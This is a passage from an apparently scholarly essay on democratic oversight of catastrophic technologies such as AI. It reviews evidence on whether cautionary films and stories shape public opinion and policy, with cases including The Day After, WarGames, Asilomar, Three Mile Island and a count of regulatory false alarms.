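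Values also affect the size of the loss in the expected-value test. Suppose a precaution reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. Someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today would say it saves 8,000 expected lives. One estimate that Cremer and Kemp cite puts the number of future people at 10¹⁶, even if humanity never leaves Earth. Someone who counts all of them would say the same precaution saves ten billion expected lives. No experiment can show which figure is right, yet the second could justify enormous sacrifices.

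Cremer and Kemp worry about "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will do more harm than good. Bostrom has considered a world in which some invention would let almost anyone destroy civilisation. In that world, he suggests, safety might require everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones so that officials could intervene in time. The case was hypothetical, but an aspiring autocrat could find the argument useful. Cremer and Kemp also point to the Cold War, when fear of a sudden attack led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear strike.

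Neither the researchers who warn about AI nor the executives who build it are elected. The researchers are not being undemocratic when they try to persuade people. The problem arises when officials adopt a small group's view of which losses matter most, and of what others should give up to prevent them, without asking anyone else. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to examine such recommendations before officials adopt them.

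Their criticism does not show that the warnings are false. They acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may be right, and that people with very different values can agree that extinction would be terrible. Someone who has no interest in a posthuman future still has a good reason to prevent an AI system from killing everyone. The public has the strongest claim to decide which precautions to take and how much to sacrifice for them, and a weaker claim to decide whether a proposed mechanism would work.

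### Ignorant or frightened majorities

Some critics think the public is not competent even to make those choices. Shaveko (2024) criticises Dahl in *The democracy and substantive justice*. He argues that governing requires virtues and skills that some people will always have more of than others, and he questions the moral basis of universal suffrage. Dahl could accept that people differ in ability, because he denies only that anyone is so much better qualified that they deserve complete and final authority.

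Cremer and Kemp go further and argue that large, diverse groups often reason better than a few experts. A simple model shows when this could be true. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question and each has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will then be right about 99.9% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. And if they all base their answer on the same film, their votes are not independent and adding more voters hardly helps. So a large group may judge very well or very badly, depending on what its members know and how they learned it.

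Fear makes the problem worse because frightened voters may neglect probabilities or accept emergency powers. But experts can make such errors too. Dahl cites an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Most chose the certain option, but when the researchers described the same choices differently, most preferred the gamble. Sophisticated participants changed their minds as often as naive ones. This supports giving all decision-makers, expert or not, time to consider the question described in more than one way.

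### People without a vote

Dahl thinks a democracy should include nearly every adult who is subject to its laws, but a global catastrophe would also kill people who live outside that democracy. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfectly fair American vote on a worldwide risk would exclude about 96% of the people who bear it. Mill's complaint about Parliament applies here, since American voters may overlook foreigners without wishing them harm.

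This is a serious objection to national decisions, but it is not a reason to leave the decision to an American company, which foreigners did not elect either. Governments can at least negotiate treaties on behalf of their citizens, although citizens of a dictatorship may have little say in those treaties.

Future people are harder to include because nobody can consult them. Somebody has to speak for them, so a little guardianship is unavoidable. Guardianship becomes dangerous if the spokesperson counts 10¹⁶ future people as votes, because they would outvote everyone alive. A more modest way to respect future people is to avoid decisions they could not reverse, a duty that present voters can understand and debate.

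### Control by governments and control by citizens

The most troubling objection is that a state may be more dangerous than a company. A company can't imprison people who disagree with it. Governments have owned nuclear weapons from the start, and the result has not been very democratic. Dahl wrote in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy", according to Arms Control Wonk (2016). The Los Angeles Times' *President Isn’t Empowered to Use Nukes First* notes that people have called these weapons "monarchal" because they concentrate military power in the executive. Van Buuren argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that secrecy and the difficulty of agreeing on strategy in advance also conflict with democracy, and concludes that no approach to nuclear strategy removes enough of these conflicts.

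Leaving AI in private hands protects people less than it seems to, because a state can pressure a company, as Hegseth did with Anthropic. It helps to separate the power to stop a technology from the power to use it. Letting an agency block the training of a dangerous model does not give it a model of its own. The agency could still abuse its veto, for example by approving only companies that support the president, so courts and legislators need to be able to review its decisions. A government that takes over a laboratory and runs its models in secret gains much more power than a veto would give it, and may do so without giving its citizens any.

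Even when a government they elected owns a technology, citizens control it only if they know what officials are doing and can change the rules and take back the authority they have delegated. They need not take part directly in every decision. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI and would rely on existing political institutions. That is compatible with Dahl's idea of delegation, as long as citizens can still control those institutions.

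Companies also use the word "democratic" for things that give citizens no control. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* (Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues) begins with a 1950s toy laboratory that came with real uranium. Buying it for their children gave parents no say over atomic energy policy. Cheap access to a chatbot likewise gives people no say over AI policy. According to *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), even asking the public which values an AI system should follow may be democratic in name only, depending on the procedure that turns people's answers into rules. If a company can choose that procedure and ignore the result, it is only consulting the public.

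Emergencies are the hardest case for citizen control, because nobody can hold a vote while a swarm of agents is breaking into computers. But citizens can decide beforehand, through their legislature, which official may order a shutdown, how long the order lasts, and which court will review it.

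## Whether stories change public opinion

If citizens are to decide how much risk to accept from a technology, it matters whether films can change their minds. Both sides in the argument over cautionary tales assume they can. Defenders hope frightening stories will lead the public to demand precautions, and critics such as Thierer fear that they will. Researchers have tested this assumption several times since the 1980s and found mostly modest effects, often not the ones either side expected.

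### A television film about nuclear war

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. About 100 million people watched. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, describes how both sides of the nuclear weapons debate prepared for the broadcast. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties to recruit members. One of them boasted that ABC was doing a $7 million advertising job for the cause. Supporters of nuclear deterrence believed just as strongly that the film would influence viewers, and the publisher of the conservative magazine National Review predicted "an ignorant public hysteria".

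In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) checked these predictions with random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. The film did not transform views of nuclear war or armaments. The one surprising change was that Americans rallied round President Reagan, whose arms policy the campaigners opposed.

The film may have had little room to change public opinion. In polls from 1982, as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze, and about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. The film showed what a nuclear war would do to Kansas, but it gave viewers no new reason to trust the Soviet Union. Viewers also interpreted the film to fit what they already thought. Overpeck describes a news programme that followed two politically active families, one for deterrence and one for the freeze. Both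 thought the film argued against deterrence. The pro-deterrence family called it propaganda, the pro-freeze family called it a slap in the face for complacent people, and neither changed its position.

A second survey found much larger effects because it asked about different things. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more prominent in people's minds, and they thought survival less likely and less desirable. They felt less able to help prevent a war, but they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities. This only partly supports New America's fear that dread leaves people unable to act.

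Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak plausibly credit the publicity around it, but several more weeks of Cold War news may also have contributed. The two surveys are compatible, because a film can make people think harder about a danger without changing what they want the government to do about it.

### Killer robots

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using films to scare the public. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested the accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she describes on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. Half of them answered questions about autonomous weapons in dry military language, and the other half answered questions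 about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". Nearly 40% of Americans strongly opposed the weapons, and the wording made almost no difference. She also found no sign that the comic-book label made the issue look silly, as some people had feared.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then ran a fuller experiment, which they summarise in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and television series they had seen, including several with murderous robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

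Neither the label nor the order of the questions significantly affected the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more so if the film questions came first. But this was true only of the most devoted viewers. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

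Devoted viewers were more opposed, but this is only a correlation, because nobody assigned them to watch films. The order of the questions was random, so its effect is better evidence that thinking about the films made fans more hostile, though this evidence comes from a small part of the sample.

The lack of a general effect is also less conclusive than it looks. With about 500 people in each group, a survey can easily miss a difference of less than about six percentage points. Most people in both groups had presumably known about *Terminator* for years, so the experiment tested the effect of thinking about such films and can't show what Americans would believe if nobody had ever made them.

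Arguments seem to affect public opinion more than labels do. In Duck of Minerva (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that public support for autonomous weapons rises when researchers present them as more necessary. A story in which the enemy already has such weapons might therefore increase support for them.

### Fans who like the technology

Devoted viewers of science fiction can be more supportive than other people of technologies that go wrong on screen. In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing technology to upload human minds to a computer, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, politics and several other factors. Viewers who felt more immersed in science fiction were also more supportive of making other planets habitable, and more likely to expect both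 technologies to arrive.

Yet mind uploading often ends badly on screen. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man imprisons uploaded minds as virtual servants. Perhaps even a grim story makes a technology seem exciting and possible. Or perhaps people who already like technology choose to watch science fiction, in which case the films may not have changed anyone's opinion. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

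Either way, the survey is a problem for Thierer's argument. If dark films reliably turned audiences against innovation, the people who watch the most of them should be the most hostile to mind uploading, and they are not. He could reply that these viewers would support it even more if they had not seen the films, but he would need an experiment to show that.

### Dystopias and political violence

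Deciding at random who sees what avoids the problem of self-selected viewers. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments that did this, with about 970 people, many of them students. Some read passages and watched clips from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel regime forces children to fight to the death. In the first experiment, another group was given *Divergent*, a similar series. Each experiment also had a group that saw nothing before answering.

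All of them then rated how justified various actions would be against a government that people perceived as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). These are the average ratings across the three experiments:

| Action | *The Hunger Games* | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

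The story made people more willing to justify radical action, but even after the clips, their average rating for armed rebellion was much closer to "never" than to "always". The effect was also less consistent than it appears in the combined figures. In the third experiment, viewers' ratings for violent protest and armed rebellion were about five points higher than those of the group that saw nothing, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a sample of that size.

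Jones and Paris found no evidence that dystopian fiction makes citizens more cynical. Trust in politicians averaged 39 among those who saw *The Hunger Games* and 37 among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, the story did not reduce people's belief that they could influence politics either.

The third experiment also compared fiction with fact. One group read and watched news about real protests in Thailand, including footage of the authorities using tear gas and water cannons. In The Critical Flame's *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, Jones and Paris report that this group was no more willing to justify political violence than people who saw nothing, while people who saw *The Hunger Games* were more willing than the news group. They suggest that people may draw political lessons more readily from an imaginary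 world. That is possible, but they compared one very popular story with one set of reports about a distant country, so the difference may be due to the particular material.

The clips had about the same effect on people who already knew *The Hunger Games* as on people who did not. Perhaps they worked partly by reminding people of the story, in which case the effect could fade as people stop thinking about it.

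It is hard to say what this implies for AI. The villain of *The Hunger Games* is a government, not a machine. A viewer who comes away more willing to resist tyrants might see one in an AI company or in the agency that regulates it.

### The average effect of a story

Single experiments depend a great deal on the story that the researchers happen to choose. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining the results of many experiments. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined studies of whether people move towards the view a story expresses. They report each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

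| What the story changed | Studies | Participants | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.19 is small but not trivial. Suppose half the people in an experiment see a story, and attitudes in each group follow a bell curve. About 65% of those who saw the story will then view its message more favourably than the average person who did not see it, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

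The figure for behaviour is the highest, but it comes from only five studies, too few to conclude that stories change what people do more than what they think. Braddock and Dillard also got mixed results on whether it matters that a story is fictional.

Other meta-analyses give lower figures. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combines 25 studies with 9,330 participants and finds a correlation of 0.063. By the same calculation, 55% of the people who saw the story would score above the average of those who didn't. Stories in audio or video had a significant effect and printed ones did not, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to warn the public with a long written scenario.

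In 14 studies that compared stories with other kinds of message, stories had a stronger effect on attitudes and intentions, both immediately and later, but not on beliefs. If that pattern holds for AI, a film might win more support for a safety law than a report would, without convincing more people that the danger is real.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of AI catastrophe stories often claim that these stories distract the public from harms that are already happening. Ted Chiang's complaint about a smokescreen is one example. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also worried that stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from more pressing issues.

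Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first and third used American participants, and the second used equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Each group read five headlines with short introductions that either warned of AI catastrophe, described immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or praised AI's benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

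The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also thought AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harms.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered people's ratings of the impact of the immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, we would expect about three to look significant by chance even if every hypothesis were false. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed significance. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, the same rating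 rose by a negligible 0.11. It is reasonable to treat the earlier drop as chance.

Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe. They also expected the two to have about the same impact, which is strange because a catastrophe could mean extinction. Many people may not have taken the catastrophe literally enough to rate its impact at the top of the scale. In any case, fear of the worst case does not seem to have stopped these participants from considering how likely it is.

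The experiments cannot show whether catastrophe stories distract institutions. A person can rate every danger as serious, but a parliamentary committee has time for only some hearings and has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* accepts that the results count against distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open how catastrophe stories affect funding and regulators' attention. To test that, researchers would have to examine budgets and agendas rather than opinions.

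The experiments also provide little evidence about support for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they supported AI policies, and gave some the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article reports only how people judged the risks. Someone can become more worried about AI and still oppose a new law because they distrust the government or think the law would fail.

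### Votes, campaigns and officials

Nearly all this research measures what people say, usually just after a brief exposure. What they do can be very different, as studies of *The Day After* show. Schofield and Pavelchak found that more people intended to join anti-nuclear activities after seeing the film. But Crossen and colleagues, who also looked at messages to Congress, the White House and anti-nuclear groups, found that it had not mobilised a new movement. ABC received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers.

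The link between stories and voting is even less direct. A voter who wants stricter rules for AI may care more about taxes, or may find that no candidate proposes such rules. None of these experiments tracked how participants voted.

A story can also affect politics without changing many minds, by giving campaigners and journalists a chance to discuss a subject. Around the broadcast of *The Day After*, members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear group, appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes. Overpeck concludes that the film prompted popular action, if not political change, and that campaigners used it in an existing debate.

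The campaign against killer robots seems to have worked in a similar way. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter 2016) draws on in-depth interviews with leading campaigners and Carpenter's own observation of key campaign events, rather than on surveys. She writes on Duck of Minerva that her conversations with people in the campaign suggested they had chosen the "killer robots" label more to interest the media than to frighten the public, and that it had worked. If so, critics who accuse the campaigners of manipulating public opinion are mistaken about where the label had its effect. It may have helped to put autonomous weapons on the agenda, where the public's existing dislike of them could help the campaign.

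Surveys are also a poor way to detect a story's effect on the few people who make decisions, because they give a president the same weight as any other viewer. If a film changed the mind of one viewer in a thousand, an ordinary poll would not detect it. The change would usually make no difference to policy, but it could make a great deal of difference if one of those viewers were a president. Ronald Reagan later wrote that *The Day After* had left him "greatly depressed".

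## What happened when stories reached policymakers

Ronald Reagan watched two frightening films in 1983, and his administration left enough documents to trace what he and his officials did next. *WarGames* led to a presidential directive within fifteen months. *The Day After* seems to have troubled him more, but it is much harder to link any of his decisions to it.

### WarGames and computer security

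In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into the main computer of NORAD, the military command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a world war. Reagan saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, he met with his advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. During the meeting, he put down his notes and described the plot. Kaplan (2016) recounts in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* that Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

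Vessey could answer quickly because a few specialists had been worried for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned in 1967 that once many people could reach a computer over a network, a skilled intruder could roam through its files. Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that ARPANET's chief scientist begged his superiors not to burden his team with a security requirement, saying it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first plane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles. This was the Collingridge dilemma, since security would have been easiest to add before any break-in had shown the need for it.

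Ware also helped the screenwriters. They doubted that an outsider could reach a military computer by telephone, and he told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. A warning that officials had neglected for sixteen years therefore reached the president through a film. The film was accurate because an expert had advised its writers, so we can infer little from it about the accuracy of films written without such advice.

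Vessey checked the story with Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham had once worked at the NSA and knew that it was breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications. He reasoned that other countries could eventually do the same to the United States. His answer concerned only the break-in. Reagan's officials could act on that plausible part of the plot without believing that a computer was about to start a war.

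The remedy was the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. It made the director of the NSA responsible for reviewing and approving security standards for government computers, including those of civilian agencies. The government was only to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies. Kaplan's claim that the directive also put the NSA in charge of business and personal computers goes further than the text.

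Some officials may have wanted a new policy even without *WarGames*. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft of that policy. According to a note attached to the CIA's copy, dated 7 September 1983, a working group had first met on 29 August to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The NSA had prepared the draft, which also covered computers. The note describes the agency's proposed role as controversial but does not mention the film. The timing still fits Kaplan's account, which he based on interviews and documents from the Reagan Library. The film probably brought the change forward and gave it the president's attention.

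The NSA took advantage of the opportunity. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy group EPIC, quotes an internal memo saying that the agency "engineered" the directive. A former NSA analyst had confirmed the danger, the NSA had drafted the remedy, and the agency's director received the new powers. The danger was real, but officials could agree that hackers were able to break into government computers without agreeing that a spy agency should set the rules for civilian ones.

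Opinion in Washington was divided. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony by Congress's auditors, called the directive a positive step. In October 1986, the steering group created by the directive issued a policy on federal information that was "sensitive, but unclassified", a category that could cover a great deal. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat and civil libertarian, did not want the National Security Agency, a secretive agency barred from spying on Americans, to have this much authority at home, and he sponsored a law to override the directive.

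The result was the U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which became law on 8 January 1988. It kept the precaution of security standards for federal computers but transferred responsibility for them to the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. The GAO had told Congress in 1987 that the bill would still let the government use the NSA's expertise, and that it made exceptions for classified and some defence information.

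The sequence of a story, a factual check, a remedy and a correction worked reasonably well here, but the steps took very different amounts of time. Reagan had his answer in a week and a directive in fifteen months. Congress took more than three further years to correct the directive. Openness was still a problem after that. The president signed a revised directive in July 1990, and a member of the public who asked for a copy that September waited a year and a half for the National Security Council (1992) to release part of the text.

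Kaplan writes that computer security soon vanished from high-level politics, and that when real intrusions brought it back about a dozen years later, senior officials were shocked by a threat their predecessors had described. The film may have had a longer effect on criminal law. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that members of Congress watched clips from it at hearings on a hacking law, which later developed into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The article describes that act as deeply flawed.

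Reagan did not always ask whether a story could come true. In March 1983, he had called on scientists to build a shield against nuclear missiles. According to New America, he borrowed language from a council led by science fiction writers and hardly consulted his own experts. The government eventually spent billions of dollars on the shield and got very little that could intercept a missile. The story was hopeful rather than cautionary, but it needed a factual check at least as much as *WarGames* did.

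### The Day After and the missile treaty

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the broadcast. He wrote in his diary that he was greatly depressed and that the country must do all it can "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". He saw no conflict between these aims, because he thought that a strong deterrent prevented war and that the United States and the Soviet Union should then negotiate to reduce their weapons. But supporters of new missiles and campaigners for disarmament could each quote the half of his sentence that suited them.

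His staff drew the same conclusion from the film. Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, urged the president to speak on television just before the broadcast (Hopkins, 1983, *The Day After*, a White House folder with a memo and drafts). He advised supporters of a strong defence not to attack the film's quality, complain about its politics or deny that nuclear war was possible. He thought they should accept that nobody could win such a war and turn the discussion to how to prevent one. In the speech he drafted, the president would have said that everything in the film could still happen under a nuclear freeze, and that both deterrence and real reductions were necessary.

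Hopkins also showed how easily a writer could reverse the film's apparent lesson. In his version, Reagan declares a freeze and cancels the new missiles for Europe. An emboldened Soviet Union closes off West Berlin and overruns West Germany, and the war unfolds much as it does in the film. Neither version is evidence of what a freeze would do, because both writers could make the policy they disliked end in disaster. To choose between the versions, viewers needed to know something about Soviet intentions.

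Admirers of the film sometimes credit it with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. There is some evidence that the film made a lasting impression on Reagan. In his memoirs, he compared it with a military briefing he received in autumn 1983 on what would happen in a nuclear war, and by January 1984 he was speaking about the Soviet Union in a more conciliatory way.

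But the treaty's main idea predated the film. The administration had already proposed eliminating the longer-range missiles of this class from Europe, and the Soviet Union had refused, as noted in Hopkins's draft speech. Reagan made that proposal in 1981. He also did not change course immediately after seeing the film. New American missiles began to arrive in West Germany within days of the broadcast, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. The treaty became possible after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and especially after he agreed in 1987 to settle this class of missiles separately from other disputes.

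The film may have strengthened a conviction that Reagan already held, and perhaps made him readier to accept an agreement when Gorbachev offered one, but no document shows that he would otherwise have refused the treaty. The influence of *WarGames* is easier to trace because it raised a question that a general could investigate in a week, and an agency already had a remedy. Reagan already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible, and people who agreed with him about that still disagreed about how to prevent it.

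### Recombinant DNA

Scientists, like presidents, have acted on imagined failures. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with DNA that could be put into *E. coli*. This bacterium is common in laboratories, and its relatives live in the human gut. Other scientists asked Berg what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people. He postponed the experiment, although nobody had fallen ill or could say how likely that was.

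In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from viruses that cause cancer or infect animals. The moratorium was voluntary, but researchers seem to have observed it.

About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Experiments that seemed harmless needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms, special air systems and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The researchers knew what kind of weakened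 bacteria they needed but did not yet have them, so some experiments had to wait while a team in Alabama bred a strain.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations in June 1976. Until then, scientists had controlled nearly the whole process. They chose who came to Asilomar and limited the discussion to accidental harm, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Their knowledge was essential for estimating whether a bacterium could survive in the gut, but it gave them no special right to decide which subjects the public could leave for later.

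Citizens became involved in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier recombinant DNA experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, invoked Frankenstein and warned that scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. After public hearings in June and July 1976, the city council asked for a three-month pause in such work, which it later extended. The city then appointed a review board of residents from outside the field, including a nun who was a nurse and a former mayor who sold heating oil.

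The board listened to scientists on both sides for several months. In January 1977, it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council passed an ordinance to that effect in February. The board resembled Dahl's minipopulus, though the city chose the members rather than drawing them at random. The case counts against the idea that frightened citizens will ban whatever they do not understand. Vellucci began by invoking Frankenstein, but the residents ended up with rules only slightly stricter than the scientists' own. Cambridge has two famous universities and many residents who depend on them, so other towns might not have been so patient.

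The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines at the beginning of 1979 and loosened them several more times, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. It did this partly because researchers had tested the feared mechanism. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. Such tests are better evidence of safety than a lack of accidents, which strict containment might also explain. Scientists have since done a vast number of similar experiments under much looser rules, without causing the epidemic some of them had feared.

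James Watson, one of the eleven who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted signing it. He had reason to, because the restrictions delayed useful research and the danger turned out to be much smaller than it had seemed. But the general moratorium lasted only about seven months, and the later rules were easy to change because most were conditions of research grants, not statutes. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none. The people who wanted looser rules were also well organised and knew the subject, advantages that opponents of an unnecessary precaution do not always have.

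### Nuclear power and The China Syndrome

Critics of cautionary tales often cite nuclear power as a case in which fear did much more harm. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a television crew that witnesses a near-disaster at a badly run nuclear plant, opened in the United States on 16 March 1979. One character says that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Twelve days after the film opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It released little radiation, and later studies found no clear effect on people's health.

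Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports the policy analyst John Graham's argument that precaution led to an unofficial moratorium on new American nuclear plants after the accident and left the country deeply dependent on fossil fuels. If fear had that effect, it probably caused many deaths, because air pollution makes coal far deadlier than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity.

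Nobody can say how much of the fear came from the film. Almost everyone who saw it in its first twelve days heard about a real accident soon afterwards, so a poll taken in April would have measured the effect of both. The two also reinforced each other, because the accident gave people a reason to see the film and the film helped them picture what might be happening inside the reactor. Suppose opposition to nuclear power rose by ten percentage points that spring, but would have risen by only six after the accident alone and by one after the film alone. The other three points would have required both, so there is no correct way to divide them. To measure the film's own effect, researchers would have had to survey similar towns with and without it before the accident on 28 March.

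The decline in orders for nuclear plants, however, began too early for either the film or the accident to have caused it. According to figures Hansen and Tickner cite, American utilities were planning or building 191 plants, and by September 1974 they had delayed 57 of them by a year or more. Fourteen months later, they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. They ordered only 11 new reactors from 1975 to 1978. Public opposition explains only part of the decline. Inflation had made it expensive to borrow money for construction, higher fuel prices had drained the utilities' finances, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

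This weakens the charge but does not refute it. After the accident, regulators imposed stricter safety requirements, which made plants more expensive and slower to build, so fear may have caused some of the later economic trouble. But France kept building reactors throughout the 1980s, although its citizens also heard about Three Mile Island. Its central government was committed to nuclear power, and a state-owned utility built the plants. How much a frightening event changes policy seems to depend heavily on who makes the decisions.

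The fear also had some basis. An official American study in 1975 put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor operates. With seventy reactors, roughly the number in the United States in 1979, that would mean one accident every four years at the high end and one every 360 years at the low end. A voter could reasonably have wanted a narrower range before supporting many more plants.

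### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

Any single case can mislead, so it would be useful to know how often regulators take precautions against dangers that do not exist. In 2001, the European Environment Agency published fourteen case studies of hazards, all about warnings that people had ignored for too long. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precautions, but received none they considered suitable. They tried to fill this gap in the second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), with Hansen and Tickner's review of alleged false alarms.

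Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had already published the underlying study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, in 2007. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm by searching for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books, including one by Allan Mazur, who examined 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s.

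For each case, they looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at national ones, and at individual studies if there was nothing else. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. They sorted the cases as follows:

| Judgment | Cases |
|---|---|
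| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution would create a risk of its own | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a label warning that the sweetener saccharin might cause cancer, American restrictions on irradiating food, extra maize planted in 1971 to offset a crop disease that did much less damage than officials expected, and a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected warnings.

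Four out of 88 is less than 5%, but that figure is too low to use as an error rate because the 88 include undecided cases, none of which is counted as a false alarm. Among the cases classified as either real or false, four out of 32 were false, or one in eight. If all the undecided risks turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, the figure would be 36 out of 64, or more than half. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on cases where the evidence was still unclear.

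Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thinks the 28 is also too high. He welcomes the attempt to count but objects that the study classifies some highly uncertain risks as real without any demonstrated harm. For example, it treats deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. If he is right, a study using criteria like these could count a false alarm as a real risk.

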